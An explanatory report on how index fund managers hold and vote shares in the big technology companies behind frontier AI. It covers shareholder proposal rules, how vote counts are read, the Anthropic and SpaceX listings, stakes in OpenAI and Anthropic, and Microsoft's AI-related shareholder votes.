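# Index funds, big-tech shares and shareholder votes on AI risk

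## Index funds, shareholder votes and the listed companies behind frontier AI

An index fund holds shares in every company in a market index, in proportion to each company's size, so its investors earn roughly what the whole market earns. Pension schemes and private savers keep a large part of their money in such funds. Because the biggest American technology companies are the biggest members of the main indexes, these savers own a good deal of Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Much of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, depends on these companies. Some train such models or own parts of the laboratories that do, and Nvidia supplies the chips.

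All five companies hold annual meetings at which shareholders vote, and in recent years shareholders have used these meetings to ask boards for reports on the risks of AI. The firms that manage index funds cast a large block of the votes on such requests, which gives them some influence over companies that matter greatly to how AI develops. The extent of that influence is harder to establish, partly because the votes are usually not binding and the fund managers cast them on behalf of the people whose money is at stake.

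### Who owns the shares and who votes them

A saver who buys into an index fund owns part of the fund. The fund, a separate legal entity with its own board, owns the company shares, such as Microsoft's, and the votes that come with them. Fund boards normally delegate the voting to the management company, which has a stewardship team. Stewardship is the industry's term for voting and holding private talks with companies on investors' behalf. American law requires the manager to vote in the interest of the fund's investors, but not to ask them what they want. Some managers now let certain investors choose among a few ready-made voting policies, and the manager decides for those who don't choose.

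BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index managers, cast most of the votes attached to index fund shares. Together they commonly hold about a fifth of a large American company's shares, though this varies by company and quarter. A company must name every holder of more than 5% of its voting shares in its proxy statement, the document it sends out before the annual meeting that lists the matters up for a vote and the board's recommendations. The biggest technology companies have usually listed Vanguard and BlackRock, while State Street has often held slightly less than 5%.

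Unlike many other large shareholders, these managers run index funds that cannot sell a company over its conduct. A manager who picks stocks can sell a company that looks reckless, and boards know it, but an index fund has committed to tracking its index. If Vanguard's stewardship team concluded that Meta was careless with AI, Vanguard's S&P 500 fund would still hold Meta at its weight in the index and would buy more of it with each new deposit. The index provider, a separate business such as S&P Dow Jones, Nasdaq, MSCI or FTSE Russell, chooses the companies. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026), a note for financial advisers, explains that the provider's rules determine both what the fund buys and when.

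The same rules determine how much of each company a fund holds. Most broad indexes weight companies in proportion to their float, the market value of the shares that the public can buy. Shares that founders or early investors have locked away do not count. Excluding them makes only a moderate difference for the five AI companies, because most of their shares trade freely, but a very large difference for a company that has just gone public, as Anthropic's case shows below.

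The five companies make up at least about a fifth of the American stock market by value. FTSE Russell (2026) valued the whole market, as measured by its Russell 3000 index, at $75.6 trillion on 30 April 2026, and put seven technology companies (the five plus Apple and Tesla) at $22.4 trillion, or about 30% of that. Nvidia was the largest company, followed by Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia and Microsoft together were therefore worth more than Apple and Tesla together, and so were Alphabet and Amazon. This means Apple and Tesla made up at most a third of the $22.4 trillion, which leaves at least $14.9 trillion for the five. Their share of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, is somewhat higher because that index leaves out thousands of smaller ones. In the spring of 2026, a saver with $10,000 in a fund that tracks the whole American market had about $2,000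 or more in these five companies.

### One proposal from filing to count

Shareholders put their requests about AI to the board through shareholder proposals. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) lists six, three of which name AI in their titles: one for a report on the company's oversight of AI data usage, one on the risks of censorship in generative AI, and one on AI tools for oil and gas production.

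Whoever filed it had to qualify under Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that requires companies to include eligible shareholder proposals in their proxy statements. US regulators have now proposed abolishing the rule. To qualify, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Each filer may submit one proposal per meeting, and the proposal and its supporting argument together may not exceed 500 words. The company must normally receive it at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy mailing. Microsoft first mailed its 2025 proxy statement on 21 October, so proposals for its 2026 meeting had to arrive by late June.

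The board can then try to persuade the filer to withdraw the proposal, usually by promising part of what the filer wants. It can also try to keep the proposal off the ballot. Companies have traditionally done this by seeking a no-action letter, in which staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) say that they would not object if the company left the proposal out. If neither works, the company prints the proposal with the board's reasons for opposing it. In 2025, Microsoft's board advised shareholders to vote against all six shareholder proposals and for every item that management had put forward.

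Proxy advisers, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, are research firms that read thousands of proxy statements and sell investors recommendations on how to vote on each item. A mid-sized pension fund with shares in several thousand companies may follow these recommendations more or less automatically. The three largest index managers have their own voting policies and staff, and treat the advisers' work as one input among several.

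Only investors who held Microsoft shares at the close of business on 30 September 2025, the record date, could vote at the meeting on 5 December. Each share carried one vote on each proposal, whereas Alphabet and Meta have a second class of shares with extra votes, which leaves their founders in control. Shareholders could vote online, by telephone or by post in the weeks before the meeting, and could change their votes until it took place. Large institutions nearly always vote early, so a board generally has a good idea of the result beforehand.

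The vote is advisory. Filers word their proposals as requests because state laws leave the running of American companies to their boards, and a proposal that ordered a board to act could break those laws. If the proposal on AI data usage had passed, Microsoft's board could lawfully have done nothing. Investors who feel ignored have the limited recourse of voting against the directors they hold responsible. Microsoft's shareholders elect every director annually, by a majority of votes cast, on the same ballot as the proposals.

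### Why one vote yields several percentages

An inspector certifies the count, and within four business days of the meeting the company reports to the SEC the number of votes for, votes against, abstentions and broker non-votes. Broker non-votes arise because most private investors hold their shares through a broker, and many never send in voting instructions. Stock exchange rules let the broker vote these shares anyway on a routine item, such as Microsoft's ratification of Deloitte as its auditor, but not on a contested item like a shareholder proposal. Shares the broker can't vote are counted as present at the meeting, but not as votes for or against.

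Suppose a company has 1,000 million shares, each with one vote. On some AI proposal 176 million vote for and 520 million against, with 24 million abstentions and 100 million broker non-votes. The holders of the remaining 180 million do not take part at all. Four people could report four different results, all of them correct:

| What goes into the denominator | Votes (millions) | Support |
|---|---|---|
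| For and against | 696 | 25.3% |
| For, against and abstentions | 720 | 24.4% |
| All shares present, broker non-votes included | 820 | 21.5% |
| All shares in existence | 1,000 | 17.6% |

Journalists and campaigners mostly use the first line. Some companies use the second, because their bylaws give an abstention the same effect as a vote against. Hardly anybody includes broker non-votes, with good reason, since they show only that a customer did not answer the broker. The last line measures what fraction of the whole company actively wanted the proposal. Certified support, the official share of votes cast in favour, corresponds to the first two lines. It covers all classes of shares, so at a company with a controlling founder it includes the founder's votes, which an estimate of outside support removes.

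The same example shows why the three largest managers matter so much. If they hold 200 million of the shares, a fifth of the company, and vote them all, they cast 29% of the votes for and against, because so many other holders don't vote either way. If all three oppose the proposal, the 176 million votes in favour come from the remaining 496 million, so the proposal won 35% of the other votes even though its official result was 25%. A filer would need about 70% of the other votes to win a majority if the three managers were opposed, but only about 30% if they were in favour.

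Fund managers' votes usually do not become public immediately. American funds must disclose each vote they cast, but they file once a year, by the end of August, for the twelve months to the end of June. A fund's vote at Microsoft's December 2026 meeting may therefore not become public until August 2027, unless the manager publishes it sooner.

The choice of denominator can also determine whether a company may exclude a resubmitted proposal. Nearly all AI proposals fail, and under Rule 14a-8 low support can keep them off a later ballot. A company may leave out a proposal on substantially the same subject as one that shareholders voted on in the previous five calendar years if the latest vote was within the previous three and support in that vote was below a threshold. The threshold is 5% if there has been one such vote in the five years, 15% if there have been two, and 25% if there have been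 three or more.

For this purpose, the SEC's staff count only votes for and against. The imaginary proposal above would therefore survive a third vote, with 25.3%, but would have fallen short if abstentions counted. Such narrow margins are plausible for a proposal with a loyal minority behind it. A shift of 200 million votes from one side to the other would far exceed them, so the three managers influence whether shareholders may resubmit a proposal as well as whether it passes, which is rare.

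### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

All this assumes that index funds invest in frontier AI only through the five companies. This was a fair assumption for funds tracking the American market until the summer of 2026, because index funds buy listed shares and the best-known independent AI laboratories were private. It was never quite accurate for global funds, which also hold Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Tencent. Two of the three largest independent laboratories have since gone public.

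SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was the first to go public, in June 2026. It contains xAI, Musk's AI developer, so SpaceX shareholders also own part of xAI. FTSE Russell and Nasdaq had changed their rules that year to let very large new listings join their indexes quickly. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026), SpaceX entered the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, about a week after its debut, and the Nasdaq-100 within a month. Funds that track an index generally must buy what the provider adds to it, so index funds have owned a frontier AI developer outside the five since summer 2026.

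Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November. It priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each on 18 November, an offering of about $81 billion, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The shares slipped below the offer price and then climbed steeply. The company was worth $1.58 trillion at the close on 3 December, just short of Meta's $1.63 trillion (MarketWatch, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026).

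Index providers are adding Anthropic on different dates. Vanguard expected the Morningstar index behind its largest American fund to add the company after five trading days, which fell in the last week of November. MSCI, whose indexes many international funds follow, scheduled its addition for 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). On those timetables, index funds already hold Anthropic shares, and more funds will have to buy them before the end of the year.

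| Index | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|
| Morningstar US Total Stock Market | Expected after five trading days, in late November (Vanguard) |
| MSCI Global Standard | Scheduled for 1 December (EconoTimes) |
| Russell 1000 | Possible after the close on 11 December (Business Standard) |
| FTSE global indexes | Expected 21 December (EconoTimes) |
| Nasdaq-100 | Confirmed for 21 December (MarketWatch) |
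| S&P 500 | November 2027 at the earliest, and only if profitable (from the rules Vanguard describes) |

Anthropic is nearly as valuable as Meta but takes up far less of an index fund, because a float-weighted index counts only the shares available for public trading. By MarketWatch's figures, the offering included 980 million of Anthropic's roughly 13 billion shares, or 7.5%. The index therefore counts about $119 billion of the company's $1.58 trillion value, which gives Anthropic less than a tenth of Meta's weight. Before the offering, Vanguard estimated that Anthropic would make up between 0.05% and 0.15% of its Total Stock Market fund. That is $5 to $15 of a $10,000 investment, compared with $2,000 or more in the five companies. The share price has risen since then, which may have pushed Anthropic's share of the fund slightly above that range. McCann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s IPO Means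 for Your Index Fund*, likewise expects this year's giant listings to have a limited effect on most index funds in the near term.

The weight should grow as insiders become free to sell. EconoTimes reports that up to 303 million restricted securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December, and up to the same number again on 5 January 2027. If holders sold all of them, the float would rise from 7.5% of the company to about 12%. McCann thinks the end of these lockups, which temporarily bar insiders from selling, will determine the long-term effect on funds.

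Anthropic is a small position in each index fund, but the funds together may hold a large part of its float. Business Standard cites an estimate by the research firm Intropic that purchases by index trackers could amount to 29% of the shares sold in the offering. That would be about 284 million shares, or a little over 2% of the whole company. This is a sizeable stake for investors who did not decide to buy it, but it would give them little power to outvote other shareholders. The new public shareholders also cannot put their own proposals on the ballot yet. The current rule requires even a holder of $25,000 in shares to have held them for a year, so those who bought in the offering cannot qualify on those shares before November 2027.

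How far the old assumption still holds depends on the fund. The S&P 500 has kept its stricter entry test, which requires twelve months of trading and positive earnings both in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. SpaceX cannot meet the trading requirement before June 2027. O'Brien (2026) noted in June, in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, that both companies were losing money when they set out to list. The many savers whose only index fund tracks the S&P 500 therefore still invest in frontier AI mainly through the five, and any interest they have in Anthropic comes through the stakes that some of the five hold in it.

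Vanguard also runs the Extended Market ETF, which holds American companies outside the S&P 500. It owns none of the five, which are all in the S&P 500, and Vanguard expected Anthropic to make up between 0.65% and 1.3% of the fund. The assumption is wrong for that fund. Funds that track the whole market now own SpaceX and Anthropic directly, but in amounts too small to change where most of their AI money is invested.

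OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. It announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for a listing, but said "it may be a while" because some of what it wanted to do would be easier as a private company. O'Brien gives its valuation at the time as $852 billion. Six months later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's entry to the Nasdaq-100, described OpenAI as still waiting to list and gave 2027 as a guess. Until it lists, an American index fund can hold an interest in OpenAI only through companies that are already listed, above all Microsoft.

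## What the listed companies own and control in AI labs

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI at the end of March 2026, so anyone with an S&P 500 fund indirectly owns a small part of OpenAI. This gives them no say in how OpenAI trains its next model. A shareholder vote at Microsoft's annual meeting doesn't bind OpenAI, and Microsoft has fewer rights at OpenAI than the size of its stake suggests.

Shareholders' influence over AI models depends on how the listed company is connected to them. The company may train models itself, own part of a lab that does, or sell chips and computing power to such a lab. Most of the five companies do more than one of these. Amazon trains its own models, owns about a seventh of Anthropic and rents chips to it, and Amazon's board has a different amount of control over each.

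### Building models in-house

Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Gemini models, and Meta trains its own models in-house. Either company can start a training run, delay a release or spend more on safety testing without a partner's consent. The chief executive can order any of these, and the board can replace the chief executive. Shareholders elect the board, which formally gives them influence over these decisions, but the founders' extra votes decide who is elected at both companies.

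Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder, but their own models have so far mattered less than those of the labs they back. Microsoft has released models under the MAI name since 2025. Its contract with OpenAI kept it from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) until the two companies lifted that restriction in October 2025.

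Amazon sells a family of AI models called Nova. In July 2026 it announced that it was winding down most of its own models in a shift towards frontier development, "where competitors have a significant head start", according to a proposal that SOC Investment Group filed for Amazon's next annual meeting. SOC works with union-sponsored pension funds, and its proposal questions whether Amazon's AI spending will earn a return, so it has no reason to describe the plan favourably. If the plan works, Amazon will have a frontier AI lab that its own board can direct.

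Nvidia's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists several AI models that the company builds and publishes openly, including Nemotron, which is for AI agents. It presents these models as a way to develop the market for AI.

### Owning part of OpenAI or Anthropic

*What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), on the technology site om.co, took the OpenAI figure from Microsoft's quarterly report. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the companies' stakes in Anthropic on the day trading began, as given in the final prospectus.

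| Stake | Size | Say in running the lab | Notable contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% (31 March 2026) | No board seat or observer | May use OpenAI's models; sells it cloud services |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% (19 November 2026) | Generally no votes | Holds notes that could become more shares |
| Alphabet in Anthropic | 13.4% (19 November 2026) | Generally no votes | May tie some funding to revenue targets |
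| Nvidia in Anthropic | About 0.9% from one purchase in November 2026, plus earlier investment | No votes on the November shares | Supplies chips |

Microsoft's 27% is an "as-converted" figure, which counts every security that could become an OpenAI share as if it already had. The stake took its present form in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It was worth $135 billion at that time, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI worth $135 billion*. The newsletter Deep Quarry notes that Microsoft would have held 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. More fundraising could reduce Microsoft's percentage again.

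Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI but has no seat on its board, where an investor with that stake in an ordinary company would expect one or two. After OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft was allowed to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, but it gave up that place in July 2024. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the business in the 2025 restructuring, as the markets site Parameter reported. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them, and its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. If Microsoft wanted to stop a model, it would therefore have to persuade the people with formal power to do so, who answer to the foundation.

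Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI give it some leverage. The agreement that Microsoft announced in October 2025 let it use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on that. OpenAI had spent much of 2025 negotiating its restructuring with Microsoft, which had real bargaining power. Microsoft's statement, which invest24 reproduces, lists its support for the new structure first among the terms. But the announced terms mostly cover Microsoft's use of models that OpenAI has already made, and none of them lets Microsoft order, delay or veto a training run. The two companies have also rewritten their contract more than once, so any single term may not last.

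Amazon and Alphabet have even less formal say at Anthropic. Both hold Class N shares, which earn the same dividends and gains as other shares but generally carry no vote. At the offer price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Alphabet's about $147 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share, held by a company they organised. That company was to have 50.1% of the votes after the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). This would let the founders win an ordinary majority vote without any other shareholder's support.

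Court disclosures from early 2025, which the investment platform Allocations summarises, showed that Google had no voting control at Anthropic, no board seat and no right to send a board observer. Fortune (2026) reported that a contract limits Google's stake to 15%.

Class N shares turn into ordinary voting shares when their holder sells them, as Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) explains. An index fund that bought Anthropic shares from Amazon could therefore vote them, although Amazon cannot. Large sales by the cloud companies would spread votes among the public shareholders, but the founders would keep their special share.

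Amazon also holds notes from its 2023 and 2024 investments in Anthropic that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, compared with an offer price of $83. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but the notes can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive that cap for the offering. Converting more notes would have given Amazon more Class N shares, and so a larger claim on Anthropic's value, but no votes.

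*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. This lets Google put pressure on Anthropic's managers without voting. However, the pressure is to sell more, which is not what the filers of AI risk proposals are seeking.

Microsoft and Nvidia own smaller stakes in Anthropic. In late 2025, Microsoft committed up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to Fortune. Both then joined a $26 billion private sale of Class N shares alongside the public offering. Nvidia agreed to buy another $10 billion of these shares, or about 120 million at $83 each, which is the 0.9% in the table.

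### What a look-through stake measures

A look-through stake is the share of a laboratory that a fund owns indirectly. To find it, multiply the fund's share of the listed company by that company's share of the laboratory. Take a manager whose funds hold 8% of Microsoft, a round number of roughly the right size for the largest index managers:

8% × 27% = 2.16%

The manager's investors own about 2.2% of OpenAI in this sense. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that share would be worth about $18 billion. If new share issues had since cut Microsoft's stake to 25%, the investors' share would be 2.0%.

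By the same calculation, a large manager with 8% of both Amazon and Alphabet has a look-through stake in Anthropic of 8% × (14.6% + 13.4%), or 2.2%. That may be as much as the direct stake that all index trackers together were expected to buy after Anthropic's offering, a little over 2%.

Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI, which means that it adds its share of OpenAI's profits or losses to its own income. Parameter reports that OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. In the next quarter, Microsoft reported net gains on OpenAI that raised its income. Over the nine months to March 2026, the gains came to $5.9 billion, mostly because the restructuring left Microsoft with a smaller percentage of a more valuable company. A saver who owns Microsoft shares has a proportional stake in these gains and losses.

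Votes do not pass through in the same way. Suppose the manager's stewardship team wants OpenAI to delay a model. It can cast 8% of the votes at Microsoft, on Microsoft's directors and on any proposal that reaches Microsoft's ballot, but its 2.2% of OpenAI gives it no vote there. Microsoft's management decides how to use Microsoft's rights under the contract, and an advisory vote cannot force it to raise the delay with OpenAI. If it does, OpenAI's board can still refuse.

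Multiplying the percentages also misrepresents control. An investor with 51% of Microsoft would have a look-through stake of 13.8% in OpenAI, yet could choose Microsoft's board and so direct everything Microsoft does at OpenAI. An investor with 8% of Microsoft could direct none of this without winning over other shareholders. The calculation is a good guide to how much a fund's investors would gain or lose from OpenAI's success, but it is of little use for working out who could change OpenAI's plans.

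### Selling chips and computing power

AI labs depend heavily on their suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses what it pays for. OpenAI has committed to buy $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to Parameter.

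A supplier could in principle slow a laboratory down by giving it less computing power. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in. But suppliers earn more when the laboratory trains more, so a cloud company that held back chips out of concern for safety would lose revenue and perhaps break a contract.

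Cloud companies have a more practical kind of power, because they decide which models to offer and can set conditions for their use. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, by Lichtenberg's account, and the cloud provider keeps a fee on each sale. A board could ask its management to require certain safety tests before a model goes on sale. The laboratory could refuse and sell elsewhere, but it would lose customers. Shareholders can influence this decision through the listed company's board, although it concerns the sale of a finished model and affects training only indirectly.

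### Nvidia, the supplier

Nvidia supplies over 80% of AI chips, according to Patel (2026), *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job*. It has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI but trains no leading general-purpose model itself. If shareholders could influence frontier AI through a supplier, Nvidia would be the obvious place to try. Its voting rules are also more favorable to shareholders than those of Alphabet or Meta.

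Nvidia has one class of shares, each with one vote, and about 24.2 billion were outstanding in April 2026. *Jensen Huang Retains Nvidia Board Nomination Rights* (Smith, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, owned roughly 3.5% in November. The three largest index managers together hold about five times as much, based on figures from Boardroom Alpha, a corporate governance data firm. Holders of 15% of the shares can call a special meeting once they have owned them for a year. A shareholder that has owned 3% for three years can put its own board candidates on the company's ballot. Each of the three managers holds enough shares to do that, but they report their holdings as passive investors and would risk losing that status by nominating directors.

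Nvidia's recent votes show that its shareholders can defeat the board, but that doing so may change little. In 2025 the board proposed removing the rules that require more than a simple majority for certain decisions. Nvidia (2025) reported 16.0 billion votes for and 0.15 billion against, or 99% in favour, but the change failed because it needed two-thirds of all shares in existence, and another 3.2 billion were broker non-votes. In June 2026 a shareholder proposal for much the same change passed against the board's advice, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board*. The proposal was advisory, so the vote did not change the rules.

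Nvidia's 2025 and 2026 ballots included no shareholder proposal on AI risk, and none is known from earlier years. The 2025 proposals concerned special meetings, the resignation of directors and workforce data, according to the voting record of the wealth manager Brewin Dolphin. In 2026, shareholders voted on proposals about voting rules, faith-based employee groups, civil liberties at work and greenhouse gas emissions.

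The emissions proposal came closest to the subject of AI risk. Green Century, a fund manager, asked Nvidia to report the emissions caused by customers' use of its products, and won 18% of the votes cast, according to *Shareholders Call for NVIDIA to Report Carbon Costs of AI* (2026). Green Century based its case on the electricity that AI data centres consume and did not address what the models running in them might be capable of.

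The gap may reflect what filers think Nvidia can do. A request to report on dangerous capabilities makes more sense at a company that trains the models and can test them. Nvidia's full board oversees risks from "Business model, including AI", along with acquisitions and investments, and none of its three committees has AI in its listed duties. A proposal could still ask how the board weighs a laboratory's conduct before Nvidia invests in it, or whether Nvidia would ever refuse a customer on safety grounds.

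Huang stepped down at Nvidia on 12 November 2026, and the shares fell by as much as 16% in early trading. That month Nvidia announced that its board was starting an independent investigation, after press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. On 20 November SOC Investment Group published a letter to the directors, with a title raising "questions regarding board oversight". According to the summary on SOC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, SOC argued that the board's "long-term complacency" could not continue and that its structure and practices needed significant change. The board reinstated Huang, reportedly under pressure from President Trump. Patel, who runs SOC, wrote in December that the shares then rose 30%.

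Patel complains that the board had not planned for Huang's departure and had let the company depend on one person. The fall in the share price supports this. Patel is less convincing in calling the recovery hype because the company's prospects had not changed. If Nvidia depends on Huang as heavily as SOC fears, Huang's return did change them. The dispute is about succession and the board's independence, and is only remotely related to how anyone develops AI. It has not led to a vote so far. SOC sent its proposals on AI spending to Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and the cloud company Oracle, not to Nvidia. Under the present federal rule, shareholders have until 12 January to submit proposals for Nvidia's 2027 ballot.

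### The shortest route to a decision about a model

Shareholders have the most direct influence over model development when the listed company builds the model itself. They elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive can change the training plan or hold back a release without anyone else's consent. When the company instead owns a stake in a laboratory, at least one more board stands between its shareholders and those decisions. The foundation controls that board at OpenAI, and the founders control it at Anthropic. When the company is a supplier, the laboratory still controls its own training, and the supplier has a financial reason to want more training.

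Alphabet and Meta own the leading in-house models, but their founders can outvote all other shareholders, including index funds. No founder controls Microsoft, but Microsoft cannot direct OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT's models. Microsoft's shareholders can still press their board about the models Microsoft trains and the safeguards it requires before putting other labs' models into its products.

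## Microsoft: AI proposals at a company with no controlling shareholder

Each Microsoft share carries one vote, and nobody owns enough shares to decide a result alone. Co-founder Bill Gates has no special class of stock, and the Gates trust no longer holds any shares, according to *Who Owns Microsoft?* (Pritchard, 2026). When an AI proposal fails at Microsoft, outside investors have rejected it. This makes Microsoft the clearest test of what index funds and other large holders want from a company involved in frontier AI.

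Those investors occasionally defeat the board. In 2021 they approved a proposal from Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, that led to a report on Microsoft's sexual harassment policies, according to GeekWire's account of the 2024 meeting. They have not yet passed a proposal on AI.

At Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, a typical shareholder proposal needed votes from about 34% of all shares to win. Microsoft told the SEC that holders could vote 7.43 billion shares and that 6.32 billion were present. Excluding broker non-votes and abstentions, about 5.12 billion votes counted for or against a typical proposal, so a majority required about 2.56 billion.

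### AI proposals from 2023 to 2025

In a proposal on Microsoft's December 2023 ballot, Arjuna asked the company to report on the risks of misinformation and disinformation that people create or spread with generative AI. The board opposed the proposal, which won about 21% of the votes. Arjuna made a similar request at the meeting on 10 December 2024, where two other groups also had AI proposals. As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, led a request for a report on the risks of supplying AI and other technology for new oil and gas production. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative watchdog, asked about "unethical or improper usage of external data" in training AI, citing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the New York Times's lawsuit against both companies.

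The board opposed all six shareholder proposals in 2024, saying Microsoft already had programmes and safeguards in each area. Shareholders rejected all six. The training data proposal received about 36% of the vote, the most of the three on AI. The other three concerned Bitcoin, weapons, and data centres in countries with poor human rights records. Glass Lewis (2024) backed the weapons proposal because more disclosure could help investors judge the risks of military work, but advised against the one on data centres.

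For the six shareholder proposals on the 2025 ballot, which the board also opposed, Microsoft (2025) certified these results:

| 2025 proposal | Request | Votes for (millions) | Certified support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data operations in human rights hotspots | Report on data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar records | 1,407 | 27.48% |
| Human rights due diligence | Report on how well Microsoft prevents customers from misusing its AI and cloud services | 1,337 | 26.34% |
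| AI data usage oversight | Annual report on improper use of outside data to train AI | 684 | 13.36% |
| AI for oil and gas | Report on climate and transition risks of AI tools sold to oil and gas companies | 448 | 8.75% |
| European Security Program | Report on the risk that the programme could serve to censor legitimate speech | 40 | 0.79% |
| Censorship in generative AI | Report on AI bias against religious or political views | 36 | 0.69% |

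Even the best of these results fell 1.15 billion votes short of a majority. If the three largest index managers held a fifth of the company, they would have about 1.49 billion votes between them. If all three cast those votes against the proposal on data centres, it would have passed had they voted for it instead.

The 2025 data proposal repeated the central words of the 2024 one. The filer asked what risks Microsoft ran by using other people's data, what the company did about those risks and how it measured whether those steps worked. According to *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*, an entry in the database of the investor network PRI, the filer's examples included Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots of what a user does and makes them searchable. Several other examples concerned OpenAI, including allegations that it had collected private information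 from the web without permission. Microsoft cannot direct how OpenAI gathers data, but it controls the data for the models it trains itself.

William Flaig, founder of the investment research firm Ridgeline Research, presented the proposal on censorship in generative AI. GeekWire reported that he quoted George Orwell's *1984* and then Copilot, Microsoft's own chatbot. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive and chairman, told shareholders that the company had turned its AI principles into "everyday engineering practice", with safeguards for fairness, transparency, security and privacy. His remarks did not answer the data proposal's most specific complaint, that Microsoft published no figures outsiders could use to judge its efforts.

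These AI proposals concerned data, speech, the climate and customers' conduct. None addressed the dangers that AI safety researchers associate with the most capable models, such as help with building weapons or behaviour that escapes human control. The votes are therefore only indirect evidence of how shareholders would treat a proposal about those dangers.

### Why the human rights proposals did better

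The due diligence proposal won 653 million more votes than the one on AI data. That is nearly 9% of all Microsoft shares, about as much as one of the largest index managers might hold, so large institutions almost certainly account for much of the gap.

They are unlikely to have been reacting to the wording of the data proposal, because nearly the same request had won about 36% a year earlier. A fall of more than 20 points in a year suggests that support for such proposals depends heavily on a few large holders and on the proxy advisers. The 13% result doesn't show that investors have settled on the view that training data doesn't matter.

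Recent news strengthened the case for the due diligence proposal. Ten weeks before the vote, Microsoft had cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after finding evidence that supported parts of a press report about surveillance. The proposal's filers could cite this as a case in which a newspaper had found a problem that Microsoft's own first review had missed. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) backed the proposal, a step GeekWire called rare for a first-time filing, but Glass Lewis opposed it.

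But the proposal on data centres did slightly better without a comparable admission from Microsoft. An individual shareholder had filed it, and it dealt mainly with the company's expansion in Saudi Arabia and the risk that governments would use its technology for surveillance or repression. Both proposals were requests for Microsoft to show how it applied a standard it had already accepted. Microsoft says it follows the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, under which companies should check for harm and report on how well their checks work. An investor can support such a request without taking a position on AI or on the conflict in question. There is no equally established standard for the ethics of training data, so it is harder to say what a good report on that subject would contain.

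The votes on the two censorship proposals show that mentioning AI does not by itself win support. Investors voted only 36 million shares for the one on generative AI, compared with 684 million for the training data proposal. Even if everyone who supported the former also supported the latter, about 95% of the votes for the training data proposal came from investors who did not support the one on censorship.

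These differences also affect later ballots. The request on generative AI censorship missed Rule 14a-8's 5% threshold for resubmission after a first vote. The requests on training data and on oil and gas, which shareholders had also voted on in 2024, missed the 15% threshold that applies after a second vote. Microsoft could therefore refuse new proposals on substantially the same subjects until late 2028. All three 2025 proposals with AI in their titles missed their thresholds, while both human rights proposals won enough support to be resubmitted.

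### Azure and the Israeli military

The due diligence dispute began with press reports about Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In early 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, and could then check the results against its own AI-enabled targeting systems.

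Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that, after interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its Azure and AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers and devices.

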